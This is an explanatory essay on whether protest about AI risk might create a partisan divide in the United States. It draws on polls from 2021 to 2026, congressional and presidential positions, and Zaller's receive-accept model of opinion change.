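# Whether protest about AI risk invites a partisan divide

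## What does it mean to say that protest could polarize AI risk?

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence might do, from lost jobs and fraud to systems more capable than people escaping human control and killing everyone. People who work on the most serious of these dangers usually call their cause AI safety. For years most of them addressed researchers, companies and officials, but some now also address the public through marches, pickets outside laboratories and groups such as PauseAI, which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems.

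In the United States, the cause of reducing AI risk has had supporters in both parties, which is unusual for a demand to regulate a large industry. Some advocates fear that protest will end this. They reason that protest will make AI a prominent issue, that onlookers will assume the protesters belong to one political camp (most likely the left), and that the other camp's party will then turn against the whole cause. Judging how likely this is requires evidence from other issues and other protests. The answer also depends on what "polarize" means, because people in this debate use the word for several different things.

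### The vocabulary

Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds and in politics. Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, calls an issue salient when many people begin to attach greater importance to it. Pollsters usually measure salience with an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. This question has known flaws, because people can think an issue is important without thinking it is a problem, and some name what they suppose everyone else cares about. Salience is also relative. People can keep only a few issues in mind, so a recession could make AI less salient without making anyone less worried about it.

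The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who hold it. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans want a law, the gap is 15 points; if the figures are reversed, it is minus 15. An issue polarizes along party lines when the size of the gap grows and stays larger, whichever party's views changed. A temporary increase doesn't count, nor does an old gap that has stopped growing.

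A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, such as a senator's speech or a president's post. A voter with no view on licensing large AI models can adopt their own party's position from such a cue. An out-party cue, which comes from the party a person opposes, can push that person in the other direction. *Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) tested both effects with survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election. John McCain's or Barack Obama's endorsement of a policy did not persuade the candidate's own side, but it did turn the opposing side against the policy. The results suggested that individual politicians caused this reaction more than party labels did.

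Activists can send a similar signal without any politician's help. A cause's activist identity is the political and social group that the public thinks its visible campaigners belong to. A movement with many Republican members would still have a left-wing activist identity if the people on television looked and sounded like left-wing protesters.

Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party is "better able to 'handle'" an issue than the other, an idea that goes back to the political scientist John Petrocik (1996, quoted in Stubager and Slothuus, 2013). In the United States, according to LSE (2022), Democrats own the environment, health care, poverty and Social Security, while Republicans own crime, national defense and terrorism. A party has a reason to talk about the issues it owns, since it gains when voters have them in mind.

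Partisan capture occurs when one party champions a cause and the other opposes it for that reason. For campaigners, this is worse than one party owning the issue. Republicans own crime, but both parties want to reduce it and argue over who would do so better. Under capture, they would disagree about whether to deal with it at all. A better-drafted bill might win over a Republican who opposes AI licensing because it would burden small firms, but one who opposes it because Democrats want it is much harder to persuade.

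Backlash occurs when campaigning for a cause moves opinion away from it. Backlash and polarization can each occur without the other, though people often use the words interchangeably.

### Four gaps that go by one name

When someone says that AI "is becoming partisan", they may have any of four gaps in mind.

The gap in worry is the difference between the parties in the share of people who think AI is dangerous. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, a gap of 24 points. The size of this gap depends a good deal on what pollsters ask and when. A year earlier, when the Pew Research Center asked whether AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers.

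People who share a fear of AI may still disagree about whether to support rules for it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Donald Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping the lead. Some people also want rules but distrust whoever would write them. Mahoning Matters, citing Pew's surveys, reported that Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how far to trust governments to regulate AI, though they were about equally concerned.

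Pollsters measure issue ownership by asking which party people trust on AI. During 2026 the lead was small and changed sides. Fox News (2026) had Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% in April, within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in September. By October, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) showed a small Democratic lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. Neither party, then, clearly owns the issue. A close overall result can still hide wide disagreement between partisans. In the Fox poll, 84% of Republicans chose their own party. That probably reflects party loyalty more than any opinion about AI, so the trust question is a poor measure of whether the issue itself has polarized.

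Another gap is between the parties' politicians. In June 2026 the journalist Anusha Mathur tried to measure it in NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, sorting members by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70% of the Republicans she could place were generally positive toward AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Mathur calls the method subjective. When she wrote to members to check her labels, so many Democratic offices objected to "critical" that she moved a dozen Democrats to "mixed". She also points out that voters are less clearly divided by party, since most people in both parties oppose data centers near their homes.

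An issue can therefore be polarized on one of these measures and not on another. Politicians may be far apart while their voters are close together, or voters in different parties may be equally worried but want different laws. The gaps in support for rules and between politicians matter most directly to anyone trying to pass a law. The gap in worry matters mainly because it may widen the other two.

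### Two ways to reach 55%

Imagine a country with two parties of equal size and no independents. At the start, 40% of each party is concerned about AI. A year of protest follows, and a new poll finds that 55% of the country is concerned. The campaign appears to have raised concern overall, but opinion within each party could have changed in several quite different ways to produce that figure.

| | Party A | Party B | Whole country | Gap |
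|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the protests | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Both parties move together | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Only one party moves | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| The parties move apart | 75% | 35% | 55% | 40 points |

If both parties end at 55%, opinion has not polarized. If Party A ends at 75% and Party B at 35%, a 40-point gap has opened and concern in Party B has fallen. With two parties of equal size, an average of 55% is compatible with any gap from zero to 90 points (100% in one party and 10% in the other), so a rise in the average doesn't show whether the parties have moved apart.

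The third row shows that polarization can happen without backlash. The gap between the parties grew by 30 points even though Party B stayed where it was and nobody turned against the cause. Backlash can also happen without polarization, as it would have if the protests had annoyed everyone and pushed concern down to 30% in both parties.

People can make the same mistake with real headlines. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In the invented country, that figure could mean 71% support in both parties, or 100% in one and 42% in the other. We would need the party breakdown to tell which, and a series of breakdowns over time to show polarization.

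### The argument, premise by premise

People who worry about protest seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put together, it comes to four premises:

1. Republicans and Democrats share a concern about AI because the issue has had a low profile.
2. Prominence gives parties a reason to take sides.
3. Protest makes AI more prominent.
4. The visible activists tie the issue to one camp.

Any one of these four claims could be false while the other three are true. For example, the parties may share the concern because their voters use the same chatbots and fear for the same jobs, rather than because the issue is obscure. In that case, publicity would not end the agreement and might strengthen it.

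The second premise fails if both parties want to take the same side. When a position is popular enough, politicians lose votes by opposing it and may compete to support it. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI safety, argues roughly this. On this view, a partisan who takes up a popular cause benefits without harming it. Still, garrison agrees that a more hostile right would be bad, but disagrees about what would make it hostile.

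As for the third premise, a protest that few people hear about doesn't change which problems people consider important. A large protest also adds little if the news already covers the subject heavily.

The fourth depends on whom people picture when they think of AI protesters. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, neighbors fighting a data center and researchers warning of catastrophe. People who pictured all three groups might not associate the cause with any political camp.

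The premises also describe two separate routes to a divide. In the first, AI becomes prominent and the parties choose sides. Attention from any source would have this effect, whether a march, an accident or a wave of layoffs. In the second, people see who is marching and decide that the cause belongs to those people. This route requires activists but not a large rise in public attention, so a small protest with a poorly chosen spokesperson might be enough.

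This matters because AI gets plenty of attention from other sources. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs, the campaign groups that can raise unlimited sums, in the 2026 midterm elections, along with 41 local ballot measures on data centers. It also cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. If prominence divides parties, all this could divide them without any protest. The case against protest therefore has to compare what happens with protest to what would have happened without it. Suppose the gap in worry between the parties would grow from 10 points to 30 without protest, and to 32 with it. Protest would then be responsible for only two points, however polarized the country looked. Protest is a serious danger only if it adds something that the other sources of attention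 would not, and association is the most likely candidate.

### Who makes the argument, and what they think capture would cost

The worry that AI risk could become polarized is older than most of the protests. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post written when Microsoft's Bing Chat was alarming its first users, drew a warning from climate change. Expert opinion on the climate had converged while half of the public grew more skeptical, and the post urged readers not to let the same thing happen with AI. It also pointed to an opportunity, since most people's beliefs about AI were still weak and did not follow existing tribal lines.

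*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* gives the most explicit account of the costs of polarization. It argues that if the public divides into "pro-safety" and "anti-safety" camps, advocates will find it harder to work with the anti-safety party. The pro-safety party's ideology will shape policy, legitimate concerns that don't fit that ideology will get less attention, and the debate will become less rational. The post favors addressing policymakers and experts, because officials already deal with risks such as biological weapons and asteroid impacts without public demand. It concedes much to the other side, including that AI may already have become politicized even though safety advocates did little to cause this.

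*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* focuses on how activists' identity can polarize AI risk. It imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid that may hit the Earth and goes on television to warn people, but posts constantly about zoning reform between appearances. Viewers start to see the asteroid as a political issue. Likewise, a skeptical Republican who sees AI campaigners weigh in on immigration or the Middle East will conclude that supporting AI safety means accepting their other positions, and will reject it. The essay regards bipartisanship as an unstable equilibrium that hostile interests will try to upset, because "a polarized issue is a stalled issue". It recommends that campaigners keep their advocacy separate from other causes and seek champions in both parties, but does not ask them to stay out of politics.

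In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the researcher and writer Leicht goes further and rejects the popular movement itself. Leicht also uses the word "capture", but to mean that other causes, such as hostility to big technology companies or worry about the environment, would take over the movement from within. If those causes already belong to the left, the effect on party politics could be similar. Leicht also thinks that a movement would damage existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and in Leicht's account they did so because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If advocates had organized that opposition beforehand, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured.

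How much capture by one party would hurt a cause depends on what one wants from government. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, treaties need two thirds, and a lasting law has to survive the other party's turn in power. But a party that adopts a cause brings it energy and votes, and much major American policy began as one party's project. Capture is also seldom complete. Guns divide the parties about as deeply as any issue, yet keeping them from people under domestic-violence restraining orders has wide support in both. Someone content with a duty to report AI accidents might get it from a bitterly divided Congress, but an international halt enforced for decades, which others think survival requires, could hardly happen without both parties.

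## Is concern about AI still shared across the parties?

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but by June 2025 the two parties were about equally concerned. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew (2025). In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were mainly concerned, in a survey of 5,023 adults from Pew's randomly recruited panel (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

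By 2025, concern stood at about 50% in both parties, which Tech Brew called a rare consensus, but they had reached that level from opposite directions. Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell nine points after 2023, from about 59%. Democrats therefore went from being about 13 points less concerned than Republicans in 2023 to 1 point more concerned in 2025. Strictly speaking, the issue depolarized, but the agreement could be temporary. If both trends continued, a new gap would open, with Democrats as the more worried party.

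Later figures suggest that concern did divide along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, covers a narrower fear, that AI might wipe out the human race. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about this. Three years later, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives did. Liberals went from being 3 points less likely than conservatives to worry to being 17 points more likely, and the rise among liberals accounts for 19 points of that 20-point change.

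These are ideological groups, though, and both parties include moderates, so the gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably smaller. In March 2026 YouGov published a party breakdown for a similar question about "a technology" ending the human race, which did not name AI. It found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned, a gap of 9 points. Fox News found a similar pattern in its polls of registered voters. Concern about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 66%, with increases across all groups and some of the largest among Democrats and liberals.

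Liberals have become much more worried about extinction from AI since 2023, while conservatives are about as worried as they were then, so the gap grew without a backlash. Pew's results are less reassuring, because some Republicans became less concerned between 2023 and 2025. Both findings can be true, since someone can get used to chatbots at work and still fear what more powerful systems might do.

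Pew asked its question again in June 2026, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down the answers by age. Overall concern had barely changed, at 52%, but in a year it rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Age is a poor substitute for a party breakdown. The rise among young adults, who lean Democratic, could mean that the parties were still drifting apart, but concern also rose among people over 65, who don't lean that way.

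### September 2026, question by question

AI was front-page news in September 2026, after employees of the AI company Anthropic warned that the technology could kill everyone and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Several pollsters ran surveys that month, and the size of the gap they found between the parties depended heavily on what they asked.

YouGov polled on September 18–21 and found a 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the share who call AI's risks very serious. Independents, at 45%, were closer to Democrats. A week later, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about three quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

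In the same AP-NORC poll, though, about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters from the same month, found that large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) had reported a similar result from a Fox News poll in May, which asked whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public or promoting innovation.

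| Question | Pollster or report, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, Sept. 18–21 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, Sept. 24–28 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Safety before innovation | *Trump and AI*, Sept. 15–16 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Balara, May 15–18 | 83% | 77% | 6 |

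Partisan gaps are wider when people judge how bad things are than when they choose between goals. Few people in either party would object to human control of AI, just as few would object to less crime, so agreement on that question is weak evidence of which laws people would accept. Counting only "very serious" answers tends to exaggerate the divide, because it groups Republicans who think the risks are somewhat serious with those who see no risk at all. The parties may well differ less in how many people worry than in how many worry intensely.

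Poll questions about AI are more informative when they mention a tradeoff. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked adults whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 86% supported the idea. Overall support this high makes it close to certain that most Republicans favor safety standards, at least when the standards are described in a single sentence. If Democrats, Republicans and independents each made up a third of the public, and every Democrat and independent was in favor, 58% of Republicans would still have to agree for overall support to reach 86%.

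Republicans like AI better than Democrats do. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes an April Fox News poll in which 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavorable one. In a May Harris poll reported in Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026), 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggests that President Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring people in his party, and that young voters, who skew left, fear for entry-level jobs. The poll can't separate these explanations.

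### Why the gap on speed may not have tripled

Taken together, polls on whether AI is moving too fast seem to show the gap between the parties narrowing in spring 2026 and widening over the summer. In a YouGov poll on May 9–11, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. In YouGov's May 29–June 1 poll, the figures were 71% and 66%, a gap of 5. An AP-NORC poll in late September found a gap of about 25 points.

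The apparent narrowing in the spring is probably an artifact. The three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100% in the first YouGov poll but only 88% in the second, where about one person in eight gave none of them. If we leave those people out, about 77% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans in the second poll thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is close to what YouGov found three weeks earlier.

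The jump to 25 points is harder to dismiss, but the two figures come from different pollsters. YouGov interviews people who have signed up for its online panel, whereas NORC uses a panel designed to represent the whole population. The questions and the surveys they appeared in also differed. Some of the increase may be real, since the September warnings and Trump's angry response to them came between the two polls. YouGov's figures for liberals and conservatives are better evidence of a widening gap, because the same pollster measured the gap both times.

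### The same people, asked twice

Pollsters can avoid part of this problem by questioning the same people again. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center did so in 2026, surveying 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. The two surveys had 1,241 people in common, and a change in that group's answers can't come from a change in who responded.

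Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results by party:

| Share who | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer | Gap, spring | Gap, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18 | 15 |
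| Expect AI's impact on the country to be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7 | 5 |

All three gaps narrowed slightly, but with only 500 to 650 people in each party, changes of two or three points could easily be chance. The large change was in opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI companies are building across the country. It rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Data centers were by then among the most prominent AI issues in American politics, so this shared shift counts against the idea that prominence must divide the parties. However, local construction is an unusual kind of issue, and four months is a short time.

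In the panel, most Republicans and most Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but the share was 22 points lower among Republicans. Only 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much. The gap arose because many more Republicans than Democrats thought the government had it about right.

Annenberg's second survey ended on July 19, before the alarm in September, so it can't rule out a sudden split in the fall. But it does make it less likely that the gap between the parties widened steadily through the first half of 2026, at least on these questions.

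### Support for rules, and trust in whoever writes them

Local US officials differed by party over AI regulation before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In 2022, 75% of Democratic officials and 43% of Republican officials agreed that the government should regulate AI. In 2023, the figures were 84% and 68%.

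The gap between the parties had halved, from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, in November 2022, and public attention to AI surged, so in this case the parties moved closer together as the issue became prominent. Hatz and colleagues caution that other things changed during that year too. Democrats, who started at 75%, also had less room to rise, but the 25-point increase among Republicans is still large.

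Officials of both parties had similar expectations of what AI would do. They disagreed much more about policy, and Democrats gave more support to almost every proposal, from stronger antitrust rules to regulation that ensures AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Among the public, though, Republicans were the more worried side in these same years. Republicans could be more afraid of AI and still want less government, so a party gap over AI rules can open without protesters, or even a disagreement about the danger.

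The parties also disagree about international cooperation. In Fox News's May poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. This is a bad sign for a treaty, because the parties split on cooperation even though these voters mostly agreed that AI needed regulation and that protecting the public should come first. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans also gave more weight than Democrats to competing with China and to economic growth.

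Trust in the government to regulate AI has changed even more. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats, so Democrats had gone from 16 points less skeptical than Republicans to 13 points more skeptical.

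The obvious explanation for the 29-point swing is that Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. People trust a government run by their own party, so the swing shouldn't be read as a change of mind about AI. Anderson and Bishop report a similar partisan split in March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the European Union to regulate AI and 36% trusted the United States, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

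The parties' views of AI companies have also diverged, though the president is a less direct explanation for this. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, the shares were 53% and 65%. The Washington Times (2026), using the Harris rankings of company reputations, also reports that the parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024 and very differently by 2026. People may be judging the companies by their new political allies. If so, a campaign aimed at those companies could please Democrats and irritate Republicans even if it never mentioned a party.

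### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Polls on which party handles AI better gave conflicting results in 2026, mostly because they offered people different answers. *Majority of voters say risks of AI outweigh the benefits* (NBC News, 2026) describes a poll of 1,000 registered voters conducted between February 27 and March 3. Voters could say that neither party was good at handling AI or that the two were about the same, and most chose one of those answers. In the Fox News poll in April, by contrast, almost nobody was undecided.

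| Poll | Time, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, no difference or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Feb.–March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, in Balara | April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University | September | 42% | 29% | 29% |

Most people with a party name their own when pollsters press them to choose which one they trust on AI, but they often choose "neither" when it is an option. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

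The wording doesn't explain everything, however. The Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls, released two weeks apart, also differ on how AI compares with other issues. In the Times/Siena poll, AI was the only issue on which Republicans led, while Democrats led by 7 points on both the economy and immigration. In the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats led by 13 points on AI, more than on the economy (6) or immigration (3). Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on a mid-September survey of 1,074 likely voters, also gave Democrats a significant advantage. The September polls lean toward the Democrats overall, but the results vary so much between pollsters that voters probably don't have a settled view of which party would handle AI better.

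In Rothschild's figures, Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. Concern has also grown fastest among young adults. If they make AI their political issue, they will bring their party preferences with them.

### Many are worried, few put it first

Most of these polls measure what people say about AI when asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) compares those answers with how much AI matters to voters. The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Among all respondents, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues.

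A quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Another 2% or so thought extinction likely and did rank it there, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Voters in general ranked AI that highly about as often, so believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made almost no difference to people's political priorities.

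Many of these people may not quite mean it. Answers about extinction depend on the wording. In YouGov's poll of the same week, 22% agreed with a statement adapted from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and half disagreed. In September, Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" that something "could" happen without thinking it likely.

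Jain prefers another explanation, that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and then opinion can move quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls already showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended it.

AI has probably become more salient since the spring, as the midterm exit poll that Gage cites suggests, but the 56% in that poll is not comparable with Jain's 6%. Voters could name any number of major factors in the exit poll, but only two top issues in the polling behind Jain's figure. The exit poll also included data centers, which many people oppose because of noise and electricity bills. Most of the polling on party and AI took place when salience was still as low as Jain's figure indicates, and few voters had yet had reason to work out what their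 party thought about it.

### What the parties' leaders did

Biden issued the first major presidential order on AI safety in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump did so in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The Washington Times lists the new administration's priorities as deregulation, infrastructure and competition with other nations.

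Republicans soon began to disagree among themselves about regulating AI. In July 2025 nearly all Republican senators were among the 99 who voted against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. That September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make developers submit advanced models for federal evaluation. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The same month Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed an AI bill of rights for the state and defended states' right to legislate.

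Trump has consistently supported the AI industry. In a February 2026 interview with NBC News, he dismissed fears about jobs, comparing them with earlier fears about the internet and robots. The main argument against slowing down has been that China would gain an advantage. In September, when the warnings from inside Anthropic made news, Trump attacked the "doomers" online. Rothschild calls his approach to AI "all-gas, no-brakes" and describes other Republicans' views as more nuanced.

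Democrats became more critical of AI during 2026 but did not agree on what to do about it. By June, most of the congressional Democrats whom NOTUS could classify were critics. In September, Rothschild found them stressing the issue's urgency but "all over the map" on policy. Voters who looked to Democratic leaders for guidance would have learned that AI was a problem but little about how to address it.

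Trump had made his position on AI clear, but many Republican voters did not know it. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% weren't sure. Asked what Trump put first in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% didn't know. Since 73% of them wanted safety first, many must disagree with Trump on this point without realizing it. When they find out, they may change their minds about AI or continue to disagree with him.

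In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to call hearings on AI and bring bills to a vote, and Trump will have to sign or veto whatever passes. Their choices will probably give voters much clearer party cues on AI than they have had so far.

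## How does attention to an issue turn into a party divide?

When an issue gets more attention, opinion can move in both parties or in only one. The political scientist John Zaller offers an explanation of the difference in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) calls his the most influential theory of how public opinion forms.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

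In Zaller's model, a message changes a person's opinion only if the person receives it and then accepts it. Receiving a message means coming across it and taking it in, which is more likely if the person follows politics closely or the message is hard to avoid. People accept a message if it fits their values and loyalties, but they often can't tell whether it does until they learn who is behind it. Someone who has never thought about licensing AI models may not know whether licensing is a conservative policy, but will notice if a politician they dislike proposes it.

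Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives Zaller's formula, which in words is:

chance of changing one's mind = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

Suppose people associate a campaign for AI rules with Party A, and half of the Party A voters who receive its message accept it, compared with a tenth of the Party B voters who do. When AI gets little attention, 20% of each party receives the message, so the campaign wins over 10% of Party A (0.2 × 0.5) and 2% of Party B (0.2 × 0.1). When AI gets a lot of attention, 80% of each party receives it, so the campaign wins over 40% of Party A and 8% of Party B, and the gap between the parties grows from 8 to 32 percentage points. If people associate the campaign with neither party, and 40% of those who receive the message in each party accept it, the campaign wins over equal shares of both parties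 at either level of attention.

| Attention to AI | Party people associate with the campaign | Party A won over | Party B won over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Party A | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
| High | Party A | 40% | 8% | 32 points |
| Low | Neither | 8% | 8% | 0 points |
| High | Neither | 32% | 32% | 0 points |

The gap between the parties equals the chance that people receive the message multiplied by the difference between the parties' acceptance rates, which the cues create. Four times as much attention therefore makes an existing gap four times as large, but if both parties accept the message at the same rate, more attention won't create a gap.

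In this example, Party B's voters still move toward the campaign, and more of them do when attention is high, so the issue polarizes without a backlash. But the campaign wins over fewer people than it would without its association with Party A. If the parties are the same size, it wins over 24% of the country at high attention, compared with 32% if people associate it with neither party.

This simple version can't explain a backlash, because a person who rejects a message keeps the same opinion. *Information, Values, and Opinion* (Zaller 1991) describes a version with two opposing streams of messages. If Party B's leaders ran a counter-campaign and the acceptance rates were reversed, then when attention is high, 40% of Party B's voters would accept their leaders' message and only 8% would accept the original one.

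According to Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of “attitude change”*, people answer survey questions with whatever considerations come to mind, and their opinions change when the balance of those considerations changes. A voter may believe both that AI will take jobs and that China will overtake any country that slows down. Months of speeches about China could bring the second belief to mind more often without removing the first.

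### Evidence for the model and against it

Vietnam provides some of the best evidence that cues drive this process. Between 1964 and 1966, a pro-war message grew stronger while an antiwar message was only beginning to spread. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, notes that moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war in those years, while highly informed liberals turned against it. This split makes sense if only the closest followers of politics had yet heard the antiwar message. We wouldn't expect it if liberals had simply thought the war through and come to oppose it.

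Cues can also bring parties together. In the summer of 1971, President Richard Nixon, a Republican, unexpectedly imposed controls on wages and prices, and commentators of all political leanings approved. *The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes a survey of political activists that was under way at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while Democratic activists, who had tended to favor controls already, hardly changed their views. The gap between the parties shrank even as attention to the issue soared, because the message came from the leader of the more skeptical party.

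The model could also explain why local officials' views on AI regulation converged after ChatGPT's release, and why opposition to data centers rose in both parties in 2026. Perhaps people did not yet associate either message with a party.

Enns disputes how much the amount of attention matters. Suppose the news carries 20 messages for a policy and 10 against. A person who follows politics receives 90% of them and a person who doesn't receives 10%, but two thirds of what each receives is favorable. Enns argues that opinions change in response to this proportion, and found that the most and least informed Americans changed their views of the Vietnam War and defense spending at the same time and in the same direction. Enns compared people by education and political knowledge, not by ideology, so the result doesn't directly contradict Zaller's finding about liberals. But it does suggest that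 a protest which doubled the coverage of both sides might change opinions very little, and that it would have to alter the mix of messages people receive to have more effect.

Dobrzynska and Blais tested Zaller's model on Canada's 1988 election, in which the Conservatives supported a free trade agreement with the United States and the two main opposition parties opposed it. They used interviews with about 80 voters on each of the campaign's 47 days. As Zaller would expect, people who knew more about politics were more likely to know the parties' positions (65% of the most aware third did, compared with 30% of the least aware third). But among those who knew the positions, the most aware did not follow their own party and values more closely than other voters did. This counts against Zaller's claim about political awareness, but less against the two steps, since party and values strongly predicted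 opinions on free trade at every level of awareness.

Coppock (2016) challenges the idea of unequal acceptance more directly. In 20 survey experiments, people of all political positions moved slightly toward the information they received, and most of the changes lasted at least 10 days. If arguments about AI worked the same way in ordinary life, more attention would move both parties. But researchers decide what everyone in an experiment reads, whereas most people choose their own news and usually hear an argument from the politician or activist making it.

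### Voters who follow their party

According to another account, party leaders are mostly responsible. Voters pick a party or candidate for reasons such as the state of the economy, then adopt that side's policies as their own.

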